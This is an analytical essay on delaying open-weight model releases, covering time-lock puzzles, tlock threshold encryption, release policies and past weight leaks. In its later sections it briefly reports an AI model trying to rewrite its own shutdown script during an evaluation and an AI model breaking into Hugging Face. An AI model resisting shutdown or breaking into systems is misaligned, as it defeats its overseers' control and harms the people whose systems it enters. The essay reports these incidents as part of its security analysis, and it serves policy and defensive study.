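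The day after Fabrot emailed the solution, a group called Cryptophage wrote that it was close to finishing too. It included Simon Peffers of the chip-design company Supranational and Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University, who had devised a new way of squaring large numbers. The group ran it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure for a particular job. They finished on 10 May after two months of computing, averaging about 15 million squarings a second.

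The FPGA was therefore about 21 times as fast as Fabrot's processor by MIT's figure for the running time, or 19.5 times by Rivest's. A one-year lock set for Fabrot's processor would have opened in 17 to 19 days on the FPGA, and a 90-day lock in less than five days.

Rivest pointed out at the time that neither solver had found a way around the 80 trillion squarings. The theory held up, but each squaring had become easier to compute, so the lock opened 15 years early.

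MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* offers a replacement puzzle from Rivest, which should take at least another 15 years to solve. Locking model weights for a few months would be easier in one respect, because the developer could measure the speed of today's machines instead of predicting the speed of those in 2034. But Fabrot's computer and Cryptophage's faster FPGA were running in the same spring. Much of the uncertainty in a short lock comes from existing machines that the developer doesn't know about.

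### Chips built for squaring

Squaring a 2,048-bit number modulo n involves many small multiplications, and a chip can do most of them at the same time. In 1996, Rivest and colleagues expected this parallelism to give little speedup, but Cryptophage's FPGA got much of its speed from it.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed from scratch for one purpose, can take the idea further. *Low-latency ASIC algorithms of modular squaring of large integers for VDF evaluation* (Mert, Öztürk and Savaş, 2022) describes circuits in which the number of layers a signal must cross grows only with the logarithm of the length of n, so doubling that length adds only a little time to each squaring. There is presumably a minimum time for each squaring, since a signal has to cross some layers however much silicon the designer uses, but nobody can say how close the best private design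 is to it.

Hardware for squaring improved quickly once people competed over it. On 1 August 2019, the VDF Alliance, a group including the Ethereum Foundation and Supranational that was developing hardware for verifiable delay functions, opened a contest to speed up repeated squaring of 1,024-bit numbers on an FPGA. Entrants started from a design that took 50 nanoseconds per squaring. Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019) records a winning time of 28.6 nanoseconds by mid-October, and the winning engineer later reduced it to 25.2. A 90-day lock based on the starting design's speed would have taken about 51 days to open with the October winner's design and about 45 with the later version.

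The chips were cheap to rent. According to Jane Street, anyone could rent a $5,000 FPGA card from Amazon for less than $3 an hour, so a two-month run would have cost under $4,500. One contestant estimated that a scaled-up version of another design from the contest could have solved LCS35 on such a card in a little over two months. The engineering was the hard part. Of the five teams that entered the first round, only two had fully working designs. One of the other designs crashed the computer it was attached to, and another ran at 40 nanoseconds per squaring but gave the wrong answer. One wrong squaring makes every later result wrong, so a solver who runs a chip too fast may lose weeks of work. Once a good design is public, though, other people can use it without repeating the engineering.

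The cryptocurrency company Chia later built ASICs for its blockchain, which depends on VDFs. Chia's *We're Going to Ludicrous Speed* (2023) describes them as the fastest VDF computers ever made, at 800,000 to a million steps a second, after more than three and a half years of research. That speed isn't directly comparable with Cryptophage's 15 million, because Chia's function squares elements of a class group, which takes longer than squaring a number modulo n. Part of the reason to build such machines is that an attacker can't be much faster than honest participants who already have close to the best possible hardware.

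Supranational's *About VDFs* suggests that an attacker should be no more than about ten times as fast as the general public. If a lottery's result must be kept from an attacker for an hour, the organisers can choose a function that takes everyone else ten hours and announce the winner the next day. This works less well for locked weights, because the delay is the whole purpose of the lock. Making the delay ten times longer keeps out the fast solver for the intended period, but everyone else has to wait ten times as long unless somebody gives them the key.

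Cryptographers have added many features to time-lock puzzles since 1996, such as computation on locked data and protection against tampering. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) points out that all these versions still get their delay from sequential computation, so faster hardware shortens the delay.

### Ethereum's experience with MinRoot

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, came closer than most projects to relying on a computed delay. It uses random numbers to decide who proposes the next blocks, and the last participant to contribute to those numbers can bias them slightly. A VDF would prevent this, just as in the stock-price lottery.

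The original plan used squaring modulo n, and a large group would have had to generate n jointly. During an audit, the security company ZenGo found an attack on the procedure for generating n. The Ethereum Foundation's researchers then turned to a new function called MinRoot, which repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a prime of about 256 bits and has no secret factors to protect. Their goal was that no attacker, even with an enormous number of processors, could compute it more than twice as fast as the standard implementation.

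Supranational built an ASIC for MinRoot that took 230 nanoseconds a round. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company privately said a more expensive design might cut this time by a factor of up to three. If so, better engineering alone could have exceeded the twofold limit.

The mathematics failed as well in 2023, when leading cryptanalysts convened by the Ethereum Foundation spent three days on MinRoot and found that many processors working in parallel could compute the root faster than one. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, accepted that this refuted the assumption behind MinRoot and two earlier functions, Sloth++ from 2018 and VeeDo from 2020. Biryukov and colleagues later estimated speed-ups of between about 4 and 42 times. Even the smallest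 speed-up needs some 33 million processors, and the estimates exclude the time needed for communication between them, so it is unclear whether anyone could build the attack. The Foundation's researchers still advised against using VDFs in Ethereum, and the project put its plans on hold even though a working chip had already been made.

These attacks target roots modulo a prime and don't open time-lock puzzles. Squaring modulo n has also had much more scrutiny, as Herold and colleagues acknowledge. But their explanation of why MinRoot had looked safe raises doubts about any computed delay. Its designers had tested it against the attacks cryptographers use on hash functions and ciphers, which turned out to be the wrong ones. Few people had studied how to gain a little speed by using a great many processors inefficiently, because in most of computing there is no reason to. One reader replied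 that the cryptographer Dan Bernstein had argued at least four years earlier that a different way of representing numbers would give parallel speed-ups for every VDF design.

No one has published a shortcut for repeated squaring in about thirty years, which is decent evidence that none exists. The evidence would be stronger if more people had spent those years looking for one.

### Factoring n with ordinary computers

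Someone who factors n can use the maker's shortcut and open the lock almost at once, however many squarings it was meant to take.

The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number from a long-running set of public challenges. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, a researcher at Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 sixteen days later, with the help of the company's AI model Claude and some idle graphics processors.

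Ordinary computers are still far from being able to factor a 2,048-bit n. The usual formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the best known method for numbers of this size, implies that factoring one would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

AI agents have also written out the known quantum method of factoring a 2,048-bit number in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs (*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, 2026). This makes it more certain that the method works as described, but it doesn't make the method faster or provide a machine to run it on. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published result, by AI or people, that factors a 2,048-bit n on ordinary computers or skips steps in the chain of squarings. That could change with less warning than in the past, because AI now helps set factoring records.

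A 90-day lock on weights is less vulnerable to advances in factoring than most encryption, because n only has to resist factoring for 90 days. After that, the weights are public anyway. An eavesdropper can store an ordinary encrypted message today and read it in twenty years if factoring becomes easy. If the maker generates a new n for each lock, nobody can begin to factor it before the lock is published.

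### Factoring n with a quantum computer

A large enough quantum computer could factor n with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. No such machine exists, but estimates of how large it would need to be have shrunk. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites a 2012 estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million.

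In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Craig Gidney lowered the estimate of the number of qubits needed to below a million. The reduction came from better methods, as Gidney kept the hardware assumptions used in 2019: a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, with one error in every thousand operations.

Researchers have since published several estimates that require fewer qubits or less time. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) gets below 100,000 qubits with error-correcting codes that need many more connections between qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) reduces the number further by using a kind of qubit that suppresses one of the two main types of error. In November, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) kept Gidney's hardware model and shortened the calculation.

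| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to factor a 2,048-bit n |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | about 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month |
| Londe, October 2026 | about 23,000 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

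The lowest qubit estimates depend on the most optimistic assumptions. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, in a layout that does not fit on a flat surface, and its codes still lack efficient decoders. Londe's figure assumes that a cat qubit goes about 100 years without a bit-flip, the type of error these qubits suppress. If a bit-flip occurs about once an hour instead, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits.

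Single figures also leave out a lot of uncertainty. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) redoes the estimate with error rates that superconducting machines have achieved. The resulting 90 percent range for a 2,048-bit number spans a factor of about forty, and its midpoint is several times higher than the conventional estimate.

For a time lock, the machine's running time matters as well as its size. A computer that needs a month to factor n would open a 90-day lock two months early but would be no use against a 30-day one. A machine that needs less than three days would open both weeks early. For delays of weeks or months, the threat is small at the moment, because someone would have to have built such a machine in secret. The threat is serious for a puzzle like Rivest's replacement, which has to last until 2034.

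### What a wrong clock does to a release of weights

Suppose a developer locks its weights with a puzzle that would take 90 days to solve on the fastest machine it knows of, and somebody starts solving it on the day of publication. The table shows what happens if the solver has a faster machine.

| Solver's speed compared with the developer's estimate | Lock opens after | Solver's head start |
|---|---|---|
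| 2 times (the limit MinRoot's designers aimed for) | 45 days | 45 days |
| 10 times (the VDF Alliance's rough limit) | 9 days | 81 days |
| 20 times (roughly the gap between the LCS35 solvers) | 4.5 days | 85.5 days |

If the solver keeps the key secret, the developer cannot tell that the lock has opened. Defenders who were counting on 90 days would keep working as if they still had the full period.

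Organizations with money and skilled chip designers, such as an intelligence agency or a large technology company, are the most likely to be in this position. They are also the best able to run a very large model. The lock holds longest against a hobbyist with a desktop computer, who could hardly use the weights of a model like GLM-5.3 anyway. A computed delay therefore protects least against the most capable actors. Some of them might be harmless or even helpful, but the developer can't choose which ones get the weights early.

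The lock can also open later than intended. If the developer sets a 90-day lock by the speed of an FPGA like Cryptophage's, and only people with processors like Fabrot's try to solve it, researchers who were promised the weights in three months will wait about five years. Rivest recognised both risks in 1999, when he noted that slower progress in chips would make his puzzle harder than intended and a breakthrough in factoring would make it easier.

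A lock that runs late is easier to fix than one that opens early. The developer still has access to its own model, so it can publish the key if the lock is late, but it can do nothing if the lock opens early. This gives a cautious developer good reason to make the puzzle perhaps ten or twenty times too long and promise to publish the key on day 90. The public would then depend on the developer to keep that promise, and the puzzle would matter only if the developer didn't.

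## Key holders, fixed dates and conditional release

The main alternative to a computed delay is to trust a key holder, an approach that Melissaris and Romailler call authority-based. The key holder times the release by an ordinary clock, so nobody has to guess how fast other people's computers are.

*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes a working version that spreads this trust over many organizations. May's paid agents were an early sketch of the idea. The paper also lists Hewlett-Packard's 2002 Time Vault Service and a 2006 design by Rabin and Thorpe, in which several parties publish locking keys and later release the matching unlocking keys. Gailly and colleagues knew of nobody who had put the 2006 design into use.

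### How tlock releases a key

The tlock scheme relies on drand, software that a group of computers runs to publish a new random value at regular intervals. The group, called the League of Entropy, has members that include companies, universities and foundations. Filecoin, a large blockchain network, uses the values to choose which participant leads each round. In early 2023 the league published a value every 30 seconds. Each value is a digital signature on the number of the current round, and tlock uses the signature as a decryption key.

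A release of weights with tlock would go like this:

1. The members of the network jointly generate a secret number, s. Each member ends up with a share of s, and nobody ever holds s itself. They also publish a public key derived from s.
2. The developer encrypts its weights with an ordinary cipher and picks a future round. At one round every 30 seconds, a 90-day lock opens 259,200 rounds from now. The developer uses the network's public key and the round number to lock the cipher's key, and publishes the result.
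3. When the round arrives, each member signs the round number with its share. Anyone can combine enough of these partial signatures into a full one, which unlocks the cipher's key.

Members never reveal their shares, even when they sign. For example, suppose three members share the secret 5, and any two of them can sign. Their shares are points on a line that starts at 5, such as 5 + 3x, so at x = 1, 2 and 3 they hold 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share alone is consistent with any secret. To sign a round, the members convert the round number into a quantity H, and two of them publish their shares multiplied by H, such as 8H and 11H. Anyone can then calculate 2 × 8H − 11H = 5H, which is the signature the secret would produce.

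If H were an ordinary number, an onlooker could divide 8H by H and learn the first member's share. The network prevents this by making H a point on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy but nobody knows a practical way to divide. The members also build the line together, so none of them knows its equation. If 13 members must cooperate instead of two, the line becomes a curve that takes 13 points to determine.

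A function called a pairing lets the developer lock something to a signature that doesn't exist yet. A pairing e takes two points and satisfies e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)^(ab). The network's public key is sG, where G is a point that everyone knows. The developer picks a random number r, publishes rG, and masks the cipher's key with e(sG, H)^r, which equals e(G, H)^(rs). Once the network has published the signature sH, anyone can compute the same value as e(rG, sH) and remove the mask. In the full scheme, r depends on the locked message, so the person decrypting can also detect tampering.

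These calculations take almost no time. On a consumer desktop processor, the faster of the two versions that Gailly and colleagues tested could lock 539 keys a second and unlock 1,014. A faster machine therefore saves only a tiny fraction of a second, and it still can't unlock a key until the network has published the signature.

Time-locking requires no extra work from the members. They sign round numbers whether or not anyone has locked a file to those rounds, and they don't know what the signatures will open. The league first had to set up a new drand network, because each signature in the original one also covered the previous signature, so nobody could know in advance what the members would sign in a given round.

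### If members collude or the network stops

In 2023 the league had 23 members, and 13 of them had to cooperate to produce a signature. Thirteen dishonest members could therefore sign a future round early and open everything locked to it. They would not have to publish the signature, so defenders might not find out, as with a puzzle solved in secret.

Fewer members are needed to cause the opposite failure, in which files stay locked past their dates. If 11 members disappear, the remaining 12 can't sign, and no file with a later date can open. If enough members return with their shares intact, they can sign the missed rounds and the files will open late, but if too many shares are permanently lost, the network can never open them. Changing the threshold makes one failure less likely and the other more likely. With a threshold of 20, a conspiracy would need 20 members, but four absent ones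 could halt the network.

The league reduces both risks by choosing members that are unlikely to fail together. Their computers are in the United States, South America, Europe and Asia, and no cloud provider hosts more than 30 percent of them. According to Gailly and colleagues, the network had not missed a round between its full launch in August 2020 and early 2023. This record is good evidence that the network is unlikely to stop, but weak evidence about collusion, because members could secretly sign future rounds early without interrupting the network.

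A model's weights could also be a more tempting target than most things people lock this way. The league's members agreed to provide random numbers, but an intelligence agency might work hard to compromise 13 of them for early access to a powerful model. A government that wanted to postpone a release would have to persuade 11 members to stop signing, which would also halt the random numbers for Filecoin and delay everyone else's locked files. The members can't delay just one file because they don't handle files.

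Faster ordinary computers don't threaten tlock, but Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that a large quantum computer could break its cryptography and expose everything locked with it. Unlike a puzzle with a fresh n, a drand network uses one public key for all its rounds, so attackers can start work long before a developer locks anything, and breaking that key would open every lock at once. Ordinary software errors are a more immediate concern. The documentation for a third-party Rust version, docs.rs' *tlock*, says that nobody has audited the code.

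Gailly and colleagues also describe a network that signs a list of conditions instead of a round number. In their example, the members release a key only after round 100 and only if a pool contains more than 999 tokens. A program on a blockchain can check both conditions, but it can't check whether an AI model is safe. If the condition were "the testers have approved the model", whoever reported the testers' verdict would in practice decide when the weights came out. A key holder can also restrict where people use the weights, as well as when, by releasing the key only to approved chips that can prove which software they are running.

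### The case for a binding date

The developer can't prevent the release of a tlock file that is already in circulation. Gailly and colleagues treat this as a benefit, and they propose tlock for uses that include embargoed documents, such as legal papers, confessions and reports of software flaws. Someone who holds such a document in readable form might lose it or be pressured to suppress it. Once the document is locked and copied, its publication no longer depends on that person.

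AI developers may likewise become less willing to publish as time passes. A model that earns money through hosted access is worth more to its developer while nobody else can run it. The developer can always say it needs another month of safety testing, and outsiders who can't see the tests can't tell whether the delay is sincere. Solaiman's worry that a few rich companies will decide who benefits from AI is more serious if those companies can postpone every release indefinitely.

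A fixed date also helps people plan. A hospital that knows when attackers will be able to download a model can schedule its software updates before then, and researchers can reserve computers to study the model. Z.ai gave people this information without any cryptography when it announced a two-week wait. A lock would also protect against the company changing its mind.

Gailly and colleagues also suggest using time-locked encryption to pass on money. The sender encrypts the key to an account so that it opens at a future date. If the transfer turns out to be unnecessary, the sender moves the money elsewhere first, and the key opens an empty account. A developer who time-locks model weights can't cancel the release this way, because the locked file contains the weights themselves.

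### The case against a binding date

Testers might discover on day 60 of a 90-day delay that a model reliably helps with growing a dangerous virus once its refusals are trained away. A developer that has only promised a release date can still cancel the release. If it has already published the weights as a tlock file, it can only ask everyone who downloaded the file to delete it, and some of them won't.

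The argument is strongest for models that could help people make biological weapons. A rival state that steals such a model has a lot to lose by using it, and other states can threaten to retaliate. Publishing the model also gives it to terrorists, who are much harder to deter, and no later agreement can take it back from them. Governments therefore have a reason to agree that nobody should publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist, much as they agreed to ban biological weapons. A developer that committed to a release before testing its model might discover that the model has those skills and be unable to stop the release.

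Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider the possibility that some future models will be too capable for any form of open release to be safe. For these models, no release date would be late enough. But a model's risk also depends on society's defenses. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a model withheld today may become less risky as the world around it changes. If the right release date depends on how quickly defenders improve, a developer can't know that date when setting the lock.

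The risk of setting a binding date depends mostly on how much the developer still expects to learn. A developer that has finished testing and sets the lock only to give software companies time for repairs has less left to discover. But people keep finding new ways to alter and combine open-weight models, so some risk of an unpleasant surprise remains.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks, since defenders who want to run it on their own machines have to wait. But for a dangerous model, the argument against a binding release date seems stronger, because publication can't be undone. The developer could still help outsiders plan by naming a date for its decision and promising to publish its reasons, without promising to release the weights.

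### Policies that tie release to evidence

Several recent policies make release depend on what the developer learns rather than on a fixed date. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published its policy in July 2026, shortly after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company proposes judging a release by whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, which mainly means whether organizations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress.

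The company recognizes that these tests conflict, because defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but every expansion of access also lets in more people who could misuse them. It proposes widening access in stages, with options such as monitored hosted access, fine-tuning on the company's servers and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports and move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

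Before releasing the Inkling models, Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests, brought in four outside organizations and fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become. It concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This decision was fairly easy because neither model was among the most capable available. The policy will be harder to follow when the evidence supports holding back a model that customers want. The company also admits that it has not worked out all the steps ahead.

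The Chinese company DeepSeek has set out its conditions in more detail. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which applies separately to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking. As 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, explains, DeepSeek puts each model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk:

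- **L1** models are below the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights.
- **L2** models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier models it uses for comparison. DeepSeek must analyze how close they come to its red lines, put safeguards in place, test them without the filters it runs on its own servers, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee.
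- **L3** models match or exceed those frontier models. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and it keeps a record of that margin.

Testing without filters is important because the filters stay on DeepSeek's servers when people download the weights. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A company that tested only its hosted service would underestimate the risk of the weights it was about to publish.

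DeepSeek can pause a release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A tlock file would rule out all three options for that set of weights.

The tiers also create a delay whose length depends on DeepSeek's rivals. Suppose DeepSeek holds back an L2 model in January and another company publishes a stronger open-weight model in April. DeepSeek's model is now below the strongest open-weight model and moves to L1, though the model itself hasn't changed. This makes some sense because holding back a model does little good once people can download a better one. But a careless rival could loosen the standard for every developer that measures risk this way. Thinking Machines Lab partly guards against this by treating the comparison with existing models as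 necessary but not sufficient. It also considers whether a model is easier to customize or use for harm than the alternatives.

DeepSeek largely judges its own compliance. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The company separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases, and its published description of each model must summarize the evaluation results and give the reasons for release. But it relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and, ChinaTechNews notes, has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such commitments when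 safety conflicts with profit. The policy is only days old, so DeepSeek has no track record under it yet.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want standards that apply to more than one company. They propose that openness should increase with demonstrated safety, and that government bodies such as AISI should develop the thresholds and tests. A developer might then have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model meets a defined standard.

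Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025 to show what happens without such standards. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. The example shows how one company's caution can achieve little if another company uses different rules. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

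Most models could remain fully open under their proposal. For a model that exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with sensitive data. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the files. Sandbox access is easier to reverse, because the developer can close an account but can't remove a copy of the weights from a university's computer. One careless researcher could also make a downloaded copy public.

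### Who can open or extend each kind of delay

The table compares a puzzle, a tlock file and a developer that simply waits. The figures for tlock are those from 2023.

| Kind of delay | Who can open it early | Who can extend it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | The developer, or anyone with a much faster machine than expected | Nobody, after publication | Faster hardware, a shortcut for squaring, or factoring n |
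| tlock on drand | The developer, or 13 of the 23 network members | 11 members, by halting the network for everyone | Collusion, lost shares, or a large quantum computer |
| Developer's own decision | The developer | The developer | A change of mind, or commercial or political pressure |

The developer appears in every row of the second column because it keeps a readable copy of its model. The cryptographic methods mainly stop the developer from publishing late, which is an odd goal for a safety measure unless the main worry is that the developer will never publish.

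A tlock file therefore suits a developer that has finished its tests and wants the public to believe its release date. It suits this purpose better than a puzzle because a predictable date matters more here than avoiding reliance on the league's members, who have a good record of keeping the network running. A developer that is still finding out what its model can do should keep control of the release decision and let outsiders check its evidence. In both cases, the unencrypted weights stay on the developer's servers until release, and a thief who copies them can use them without a key or anyone's approval.

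## Leaks and theft before the release date

A developer that announces a model today and publishes its weights in 90 days will usually want to use the model in the meantime, which requires unlocked copies. Engineers save versions of the weights during training. If the developer offers hosted access, its servers have to load the weights in a form their chips can compute with. Outside testers may have copies too.

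Publishing a locked file early also makes its short key a target for theft, since anyone with the key can open the copies already in circulation. The developer can avoid this risk by erasing the key, and it loses little because it can still publish its readable copy on the release date.

A developer can do very little after a leak. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, expect it to be very hard to stop people from using powerful weights that have reached the public or malicious actors. They list one possible protection, building models that run only on particular hardware, but place it in their lowest category of readiness, for ideas that lack even working prototypes.

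The harm from a leak depends on who gets the weights. Posting them publicly ends the delay for everyone, though defenders at least know it has ended. If an intelligence agency steals them and keeps quiet, the delay still holds back everyone else, but defenders don't know that one of their most capable opponents already has the model.

### Who can leak a model

The developer's own staff are the most obvious risk, since some of them need the weights to do their jobs. A 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy separated ordinary insiders from "sophisticated" ones, who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The US government has also treated employees as a risk. Its export order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic as well as customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

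Contractors can greatly outnumber staff. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its platforms for collecting human feedback while the filters against biological weapons were switched off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's August risk report. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor. The contractors could use the models but not download them. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

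Early recipients include testers, partner companies and favored customers, all of whom have their own staff and contractors. Cloud companies are another risk because many developers train and serve their models on rented machines, and the cloud company controls the buildings and much of the software. No public case of leaked weights seems to have started with a cloud company.

The remaining group is intruders, who may be criminals, spies or researchers testing a company's defenses. In October 2026, a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Cathedral's researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that they did not reach source code or model weights, that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral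 reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. AI models can also be intruders. In July, one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, where many developers store their weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Miqu

In August 2022 the company Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release and treats this as a warning that staged releases need protection against leaks.

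However, the leak may have made the weights public only slightly early. Stability AI announced a first release to researchers on 10 August and published the weights itself on 22 August, also 12 days later. If Solaiman counted from that announcement, the leak came at about the time of the official release. Even a leak on the first day would have preceded the official release by less than two weeks.

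The leak of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, was more serious. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights, which it granted case by case for noncommercial use. By 3 March the files were circulating publicly. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recall the ones people already had. Within about two weeks of the leak, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to criticize how the company had handled the release.

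Meta had not set a date for LLaMA's general release, so the loss can't be measured against a planned delay. A rough substitute is the date Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which was 18 July 2023. If LLaMA's weights had stayed restricted until then, the restriction would have lasted 144 days. It lasted seven, so the leak cut it by about 95 percent. This may understate the loss, because the leak could have made Meta more willing to publish Llama 2, and without it the restriction might have lasted longer.

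An anonymous account posted the third model on Hugging Face in late January 2024 under the name Miqu. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its servers. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized copy of an old Mistral model. Mensch did not demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

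Mistral had not promised to publish this model either, so the leak ended an indefinite restriction rather than a delay. According to Mensch, the company had finished the main part of the training in late September 2023, about four months before the leak. Hobbyists then built popular modified versions of the model. Mistral could be relaxed about this because it already had better models and nobody thought Miqu was dangerous. If a developer had been withholding a model because of its skill at hacking, a similar leak would have eliminated all the time remaining before release.

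Neither the Miqu leak nor the LLaMA leak seems to have required a break-in. Mistral had given the Miqu weights to a customer, and Meta had given LLaMA's to approved researchers, one of whom was probably the source of the leak. Solaiman, whose paper covers systems released before LLaMA, had already said that restricting who may download a model is unreliable, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer can't see when one of them passes the weights on. Solaiman still thought such restrictions worth having because they make sharing harder.

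### Unauthorized access in 2026

There seems to be no confirmed leak or theft of a leading developer's withheld weights in 2025 or 2026, but people have used a restricted model without permission.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported on it about two weeks later, though apparently not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said at the time that it had no evidence of access beyond one vendor's environment.

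Members of this group gained access to the model less than a day into the restricted period. They did not obtain its weights, so the model remained restricted for everyone else. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article nevertheless calls the incident a leak.

Anthropic's August report describes what may be the same incident. After an outside tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web does not link these contractors to the Discord group, but the month, the model and the involvement of a contractor all match. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the exposure within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

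Those 90 minutes show the advantage of hosted access. Anthropic also acted quickly on the export order, announcing the shutdown on 12 June, the same day the order arrived at 5:21 pm. If the contractors had copied the weights of Mythos Preview, they would still have had the model even if Anthropic had closed their accounts just as quickly.

### Leaks that stay secret

The public learned about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because somebody posted the files. A government that stole weights to use them would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the company might not notice the theft or might prefer not to tell customers and investors. The known cases are therefore better evidence about enthusiasts and careless partners than about spies, and counting them is a poor way to estimate the risk of theft.

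Anthropic's records show how a company can miss failures in its own safeguards. The mistake that switched off the biological filters also switched off the logging, so staff could find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its February risk report. After discovering the gap, it wrote that it now considered similar undiscovered problems more likely. It also learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview from an outsider rather than from its own monitoring.

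David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, and it concerns use of the model rather than possession of its weights. But nothing in the public record rules out a secret theft of this model or another.

### How well developers protect their weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a five-level scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights. Each level is matched to a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

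| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
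| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged at the time that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

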